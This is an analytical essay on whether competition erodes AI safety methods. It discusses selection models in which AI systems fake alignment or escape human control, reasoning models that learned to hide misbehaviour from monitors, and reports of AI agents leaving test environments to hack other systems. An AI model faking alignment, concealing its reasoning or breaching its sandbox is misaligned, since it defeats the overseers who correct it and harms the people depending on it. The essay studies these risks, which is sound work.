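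People also have to keep spending time and money on targeting. If a company tests several AI systems and buys the safest, it pays for the tests, but everyone shares in the safer world that results. Lo and Zhao show that when targeting brings no private benefit, those who do it lose ground to those who don't, until both targeting and alignment disappear. A private benefit can prevent this, but often only if enough others are already targeting. Below that threshold, there is too little aligned AI for the benefit to make up for the effort.

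In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties favour real alignment only if they are neither too weak nor too strong. Lo and Zhao suppose that people cut the growth of any system they judge self-directed, but judge wrongly 10 percent of the time. Alignment slows growth by 10 percent, faking it by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. A penalty that cuts growth by less than about 12 percent is too weak to make compliance worthwhile. Between about 12 and 56 percent, compliant systems grow fastest. Above that, fakes grow fastest, because people sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise successful fakes. With a penalty of 90 percent, compliant systems grow at 82 percent of the full rate and fakes at 85 percent.

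More accurate judgement would help more than harsher penalties in this example. If the error rate fell to 1 percent, selection would favour compliance at any penalty above about 10 percent. But if faking cost less than complying, no penalty would work. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

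Even when penalties produce real alignment, that alignment may not last after people lift the penalties. If people then help all systems equally, alignment is again only a disadvantage. With a disadvantage of 5 percent a cycle, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value after fifty normal cycles.

Finally, selection may favour too little alignment to protect people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population to grow and self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong, people eventually need more than half of AI activity to be aligned. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 percent of 400,000 random draws from ranges that Lo and Zhao chose. A 5 percent reward raised this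 to 10.7 percent, and a 20 percent reward to 36.4 percent. These figures aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured the inputs, but they suggest that regular rewards could have a much larger effect than help after failures.

### Institutions that need people

Governments and companies also depend on people, which may explain why they serve people as well as they do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people keep institutions in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, but also because institutions need them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies supply what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments similarly need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded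 by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

If AI did most of this work, people would lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people who no longer earned wages would have less to offer as a reward, and AI systems that could maintain themselves would need less human help. Government payments could replace the wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that did not depend on them.

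Under Lo and Zhao's theorem, even an institution that needs people has a reason to treat them well only if they can help it more when it does. Workers can leave for a better employer, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues mention human trafficking, which markets still support. Traffickers need the people they exploit, but those people can't easily take their labour elsewhere. People's influence over AI could therefore shrink before AI stops needing them, if they can no longer choose between systems or do without any of them.

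Lo and Zhao model the last of these possibilities. Suppose that staying able to manage without AI reduces people's growth by 30 percent in normal times, and that the AI on which everything depends has a 6 percent chance of failing in each human generation. Selection among people then favours only 20 percent independence. If fully independent people could impose a penalty of at most 50 percent on AI, and alignment put AI at a 20 percent disadvantage, people would need to be at least 40 percent independent to make compliance worthwhile. More reliable AI widens the gap, because people have less reason to prepare for its failure.

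These outcomes are far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI does not replace most human work, people will keep much of their income and bargaining power.

### How well does the model fit today's market?

Two features of the present market favour alignment. AI developers depend on people for nearly all their resources, so customers and investors could in principle reward alignment with much more than most safety methods cost. People also control which systems developers train and release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. The experiments with self-copying models suggest this control could weaken, but people still have to build and power the hardware.

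Targeting accuracy is a greater problem, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of behaviour. Customers quickly notice whether an AI system follows instructions, gives wrong answers or insults them, so developers have good reason to pay for improvements in these areas, as Cowen expected. But customers who judge by their own experience will do little better than chance at recognising a method that prevents rare disasters, and tests can miss rare failures too, as Müller and colleagues warn. The model therefore supports both Cowen's optimism about visible helpfulness and the selection-pressure argument about hidden safety. Which applies to an alignment method depends largely on whether buyers can see what the method does.

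The insurance result fits the market less well. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that would wipe out a lineage unless people restored it, so they can't estimate *p*. Developers also keep copies of their models, and after a technical fault they will probably restore whatever earns money, aligned or not. A scandal might be closer to what Lo and Zhao have in mind, because customers and regulators could then decide whether to accept the system again based on how it had behaved.

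Lo and Zhao's main calculation lets the instances in a lineage act independently, so a lineage can be 20 percent aligned. But a developer who builds a safety method into a model usually gives it to every copy. In an appendix, they consider lineages whose instances all act together, so alignment is all or nothing. With a 2 percent failure rate, a 10 percent cost and no rewards, full alignment would need a targeting accuracy of about 99.4 percent, even if the lineage couldn't restore itself at all.

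The result about rewards is more robust. If *rB* is at least *c*, alignment does at least as well as the alternative in every cycle, whether or not the instances act together. The result hardly depends on evolution, since a developer who compared a safety method's extra revenue with its cost would make the same decision. Safety advocates can therefore help a costly method survive without making it cheaper. For example, an independent inspection that raised buyers' accuracy from 55 to 80 percent would cut the reward they needed to offer by five sixths. But someone would have to pay for the inspection, and buyers who hadn't contributed could also use the results.

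## How many developers are at the frontier, and how fast do others catch up?

The second premise is that several developers can build comparable systems and at least one of them will leave out the safety method. The number of developers who can build such systems depends on what counts as comparable. A reasonable test is whether a developer's best public model is at least as capable as the best model publicly available six months earlier. By this test, there were at least five frontier developers in early December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon.

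Anthropic and OpenAI qualify easily. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. October's *Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 that month, level with an Anthropic model about six weeks older. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, and Amazon qualify on a different index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the best public model of 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo with the best of 177 days earlier, so Amazon only just qualifies.

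With a cutoff of two months, these figures would leave only Anthropic and OpenAI. The count also depends on the index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that on another index in October the Moonshot model scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta may also belong in the count. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists their models among those the Moonshot model overtook. The number could therefore range from two to about eight, and the premise requires only two.

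### What keeps others out

A leading developer needs an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers used for research, training and serving customers, in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
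|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest. Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bogaart and colleagues, who count compute by location rather than ownership, put China's share of the compute delivered since 2022 at about 10 percent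 and the American share at 72 percent.

A newcomer with enough money could still rent compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That option may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have a 20 percent share and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Cost is also a serious obstacle, since OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

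But catching up takes much less compute than leading. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148. Moonshot trained its model with about an eleventh as much compute. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and neither model's compute figure includes the experiments before the final training run, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

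A shortage of compute may restrict a follower more in selling a model than in training one. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Premise 2 requires followers to expand into the leaders' markets, but many companies that can match the leaders' models can't yet do so. Moonshot worked around its shortage by publishing the model's parameters so that other companies could run it on their own chips.

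Talent seems to be a smaller barrier. The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the followers' progress to plentiful talent and enough compute. It predicts that data will become a larger obstacle, because developers increasingly train models on the kinds of work that customers do, and the leaders have more customers to learn from. It also predicts that Chinese developers of open models will run short of funding before their American competitors, and that the effect on their models will be visible three to nine months later.

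### How long the lag is

Most measurements of the catch-up lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. This comparison is useful here because a person who downloads a model can often remove its safety training and doesn't have to run the developer's other safeguards.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch AI resampled them many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, which is a generous standard. When it required the open model's estimated score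 to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

Raschka's figure of 93 days is for a single date, and the date makes a large difference. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. An average over several months includes the days just after a strong release and the long waits between releases.

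The lag also varies by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

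Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is at the long end of that range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). AISI had warned that its own range did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April. So the two estimates don't necessarily conflict, and it's hard to infer a trend from them.

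Developers can also prepare more easily for public benchmarks, whose questions they can read, than for private ones. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The lag has been roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. If test preparation explains this difference, a customer with an unusual task would probably notice a lag closer to the longer figure.

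The true lag may be longer than even eight to ten months, because all these methods date a capability from its public release. For example, a closed developer might finish a model in January, use it internally and release it in April, while an open developer finishes an equally good model in July and releases it in August. The measured lag would be four months, but the actual lag would be six. The measured lag is too short whenever leaders hold models back for longer than followers do. That seems likely, since Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For the selection argument, the public lag matters for winning customers, and the internal lag matters for anything a developer does with AI internally, including research on the next model.

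### Does copying explain the short lag?

Followers can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers similar to the rest. This saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. It requires only a customer's access to the stronger model, so the follower can't start until the leader makes that model available to customers.

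People who follow open models closely are unsure how much distillation helps others catch up. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought in February that constant distillation probably explained a large part of the catching up. He also thought it was becoming less relevant, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting rewards for success, and a follower can't copy that experience from finished answers. By mid-2026 his newsletter, Interconnects, described distillation as helpful but "not a panacea", and predicted that new restrictions on it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

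These views are compatible if followers could replace distillation with other methods at a moderate cost. The best evidence would come from observing whether the lag lengthened after leaders effectively blocked distillation. Until then, Lambert's forecast that open models will keep trailing by six to nine months is a judgement about several causes whose effects nobody has separated.

Distillation could even help a safety method spread a little. If company A releases only answers that its checking program has approved, a follower that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit without paying for the program. But the follower wouldn't have the program itself, so its model would lack protection on requests unlike the ones whose answers it trained on.

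### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how rivalry affects safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish takes everything. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

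A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *k*, where *k* is the level of enmity. At *k* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *k* = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose full safety, so the incentive to cut safety arises only when there are at least two teams.

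Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.3, and enmity is at its maximum. The team behind gains nothing by losing, so it is willing to cut its safety to zero. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety is no more than 0.3, so it chooses 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. If enmity (*k*) is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The other team would have to go below 0.3 to win, and it gets at least as much by letting the leader win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to it. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *k*, up to a maximum of 1.

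The number of teams matters because more teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two. What the teams know matters as well. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 4, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

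The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can win with a small cut in safety, and its rival has to respond. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning from the same cut. Danger also rises when teams differ less in capability. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1, so that cutting safety can make up for any lack of capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five, even when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but when teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing, a third team can make the outcome slightly safer, because the winner is likely to be more capable.

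Developers today publish benchmark scores, which puts them nearer to the bottom row of the table than the top. That doesn't mean they should keep everything secret, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability. The model also doesn't let teams make agreements, which would require them to know a good deal about each other.

The model also assumes a single race for a decisive prize, in which whoever comes second has no further influence. This differs from the gradual process in which company B takes customers from company A. The model supports the idea that rivals cut safety under pressure, but it doesn't show that a careless developer who arrives later would gain on the others.

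### How much safety a lead could buy

For a particular safety method, the relevant lead is over the nearest developer that would leave the method out. A developer's lead over its closest rival may be tiny. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so neither company had a measurable public lead. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used the method and only the developers of open models didn't, the three could draw on their joint lead, as Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness allows.

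As a rough estimate, a three-month delay on every model, about as long as the extra steps for InstructGPT eventually took, would use up nearly all of the lead in Raschka's December figure but well under half of the lead measured on private benchmarks. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next as long as work on the next model continued in the meantime.

A loss of computing power can also be expressed as a delay. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, giving up 5 percent of its compute sets a developer back about two weeks, giving up 10 percent sets it back four weeks, and giving up half sets it back six months. Developers with a three-month lead could therefore give up about 29 percent of their compute and stay level with their followers, if compute were all that mattered. Better algorithms also improve models every year, which shortens these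 delays further. This suggests that a group of careful developers could use many of the proposed safety methods, as long as the methods didn't also drive away the customers who pay for next year's compute.

Developers with a lead might use it to earn more rather than to improve safety. Anthropic is unusual in having said publicly what it would do with a lead.

### When a lagging system matters

If a careless developer stayed four months behind and did no great harm, the most influential AI would still belong to a careful developer. Careless followers support the selection-pressure argument only if they narrow the gap or are dangerous while still behind.

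Followers might gain ground on price. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at list prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A customer whose work either model can do has little reason to care which is newer. But savings of 60 to 98 percent are far larger than the cost of most safety methods, so followers would probably be cheaper even if they adopted every safeguard that the leaders use. Gaining customers through lower prices therefore wouldn't show that followers had succeeded by leaving out safety.

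The danger from a lagging system is better documented. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, the company's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's experiments also suggest that the danger is real. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an offline test, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

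An attacker could do this kind of damage with a model that almost nobody else used. Competition didn't remove the leaders' safeguards, and cheaper safeguards at Anthropic wouldn't have made GLM-5.3 safer unless Zhipu had adopted them. Some followers take precautions. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For this kind of harm, a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems, which AISI estimates at four to seven months.

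## What stops a developer from dropping a costly safety method?

The third premise is that nothing compels a developer to use a safety method it would rather leave out. A developer might still keep the method because it has promised to, because its rivals use it, or because a government could punish it for stopping. Until the summer of 2026, the industry relied mostly on promises, and competition had already changed the best-known one.

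### Promises that depend on rivals

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it committed to pausing the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

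Anthropic's main reason was its worry about pausing while others continued, which it called a collective action problem. Anthropic (2026) also said that its existing safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, had proved affordable, but that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models by itself. RAND, a research institute, had judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Tests of dangerous abilities were also ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high.

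Anthropic therefore kept its existing safeguards and gave up a promise about more expensive ones. In the earlier notation, *T*\* was above zero even for a company acting alone, but Anthropic expected the cost of later safeguards to exceed *T*\*. This fits the weak form of the argument better than the strong form, which predicts that the company will eventually drop even the existing safeguards. But those have been in place only since May 2025, so it is too early to say that they will last.

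Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made this much easier. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then also have to press the US government to act.

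OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's was, because a rival has to release a system first. But if every developer followed OpenAI's rule, one careless release could still lower safeguards across the industry to only slightly above the careless developer's.

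Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of these commitments concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

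| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
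| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case that matters most for the selection-pressure argument, where a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case, although it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The two commitments to delay apply when delay would least harm Anthropic's competitive position, because either nobody is near enough to overtake it or everybody near enough is being careful too. They are also hard to trigger. With followers three or four months behind on public measures, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close, and the second commitment no longer applies if even one close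 competitor is careless.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also report how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These steps make it harder to use competition as an excuse, but people inside the company or appointed by it carry them out, and the board can change the policy that requires them.

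According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did less. Since the rewrite, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. They worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny, and pausing would have been a convincing warning to governments. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies deployment will probably neither attract that scrutiny nor give governments a convincing warning. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and that a company that blames a collective action problem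 should campaign harder for regulation.

They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Any promise of this form has the same problem. A company under pressure can leave the wording unchanged but become slower to conclude that the conditions for acting have been met, so an unchanged policy is weak evidence of unchanged behaviour.

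### A voluntary delay

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the delay affected public release and employee use. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work.

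Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't show that they rewarded caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, and some investors may have bought the shares because they thought the company had an unusually powerful model. Anthropic also held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time, so by that measure it was in the lead when it delayed.

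Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can spread good practices as well as remove them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes a leading company can spread good practices most effectively, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

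In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the bargain is a good one. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own standard of safety is badly inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. If Amodei is right, a safety practice can attract staff, which makes the growth gap *d* smaller or even negative. But recruits, like customers, can reward only the practices they know about.

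Amodei's proposals also give a rough idea of how much restraint a developer will accept alone. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. It may have chosen a shorter period partly because this is a trial, but the difference is what one would expect if *T*\* were much higher for developers acting together.

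### When does a promise help?

Whether a promise can hold depends on what a developer gains by breaking it. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to use a safety method. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B uses the method | B skips the method |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the method | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips the method | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B uses the method, A gets 3 by using it and 4 by skipping it. If B skips it, A gets 0 by using it and 1 by skipping it. The same is true for B, so each company does better by skipping the method, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

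Now suppose a company that skips the method while the other uses it gets 2 instead of 4. A's best choice is to do whatever B does. This is an assurance game, in which both companies will use the method if each is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A should use it if B is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

That confidence is harder to reach with more companies. If A has four rivals and any one of them can spoil the result by skipping the method, A needs to believe that all four will use it. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of using it, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, each rival would have to be about 84 percent likely to use the method.

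Customers could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by leaving a careless company for a careful one. If both companies skip the method, customers have no careful company to switch to, so the payoff in that case stays at 1. Fear of a disaster could have the same effect. Suppose a company believes that being the only careless one carries more than a 25 percent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Its expected payoff from being careless then falls from 4 to below 3, and it would rather be careful as long as its rival is.

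Companies may disagree about that chance, and the less worried one can lead both to skip the method. If A puts the chance at 40 percent and B at 10 percent, being the only company to skip the method is worth 2.4 to A and 3.6 to B. B will skip it even if A uses it. Knowing this, A will do better by skipping it too, although A would have used it if B had been equally worried.

A penalty works differently because it applies whatever the other company does. In the original table, skipping the method always gains a company 1, so an expected penalty of more than 1 makes using the method the better choice in every case, and A no longer needs to trust B. But the fine must be larger if some violations go undetected. If an authority catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 4, which is all that a company earns when it alone skips the method.

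### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people recruited online, and time limits and a comprehension test excluded most of the others. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward a step and a half. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

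The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

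After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted both effects before collecting any data. They added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis adjusted for such differences between groups, the effect of the maximum risk was not statistically significant.

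The prize may explain why the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, this adds only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the expected earnings are about 99 points. In the real industry, few savings on safety would decide a race with so little added risk.

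Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals' moves. When players had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. For someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, that means a chance of about 65 percent after an Unsafe one. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

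The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

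The experiment also differs from the prisoner's dilemma because two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, not a careful rival or the public. Fernández Domingos and Han add that real races have more participants, as well as regulators and reputations at stake. Their results modestly support the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, so that one careless move can lead to another. Participants also chose Safe about 42 percent of the time although nobody made them, but so little money was at stake that this is weak evidence of how a company would act.

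### What governments can compel

The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

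A fine of 3 percent of revenue would not by itself stop a developer from dropping an expensive safety method. If dropping the method saved 5 percent of revenue, the developer would still gain 2 percent after paying the maximum fine every year. The power to restrict access to the European market is a stronger threat, because losing that market would cost most developers far more.

These powers protect a particular method only if the law requires it, or requires a result that the developer can't achieve without it. Anthropic says that the EU, California and New York have started to require developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A developer can publish such a framework and still choose a cheaper method if it can defend the choice. Regulators would find it hard to object if nobody could measure the difference in safety between the two methods.

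The US government has intervened more abruptly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

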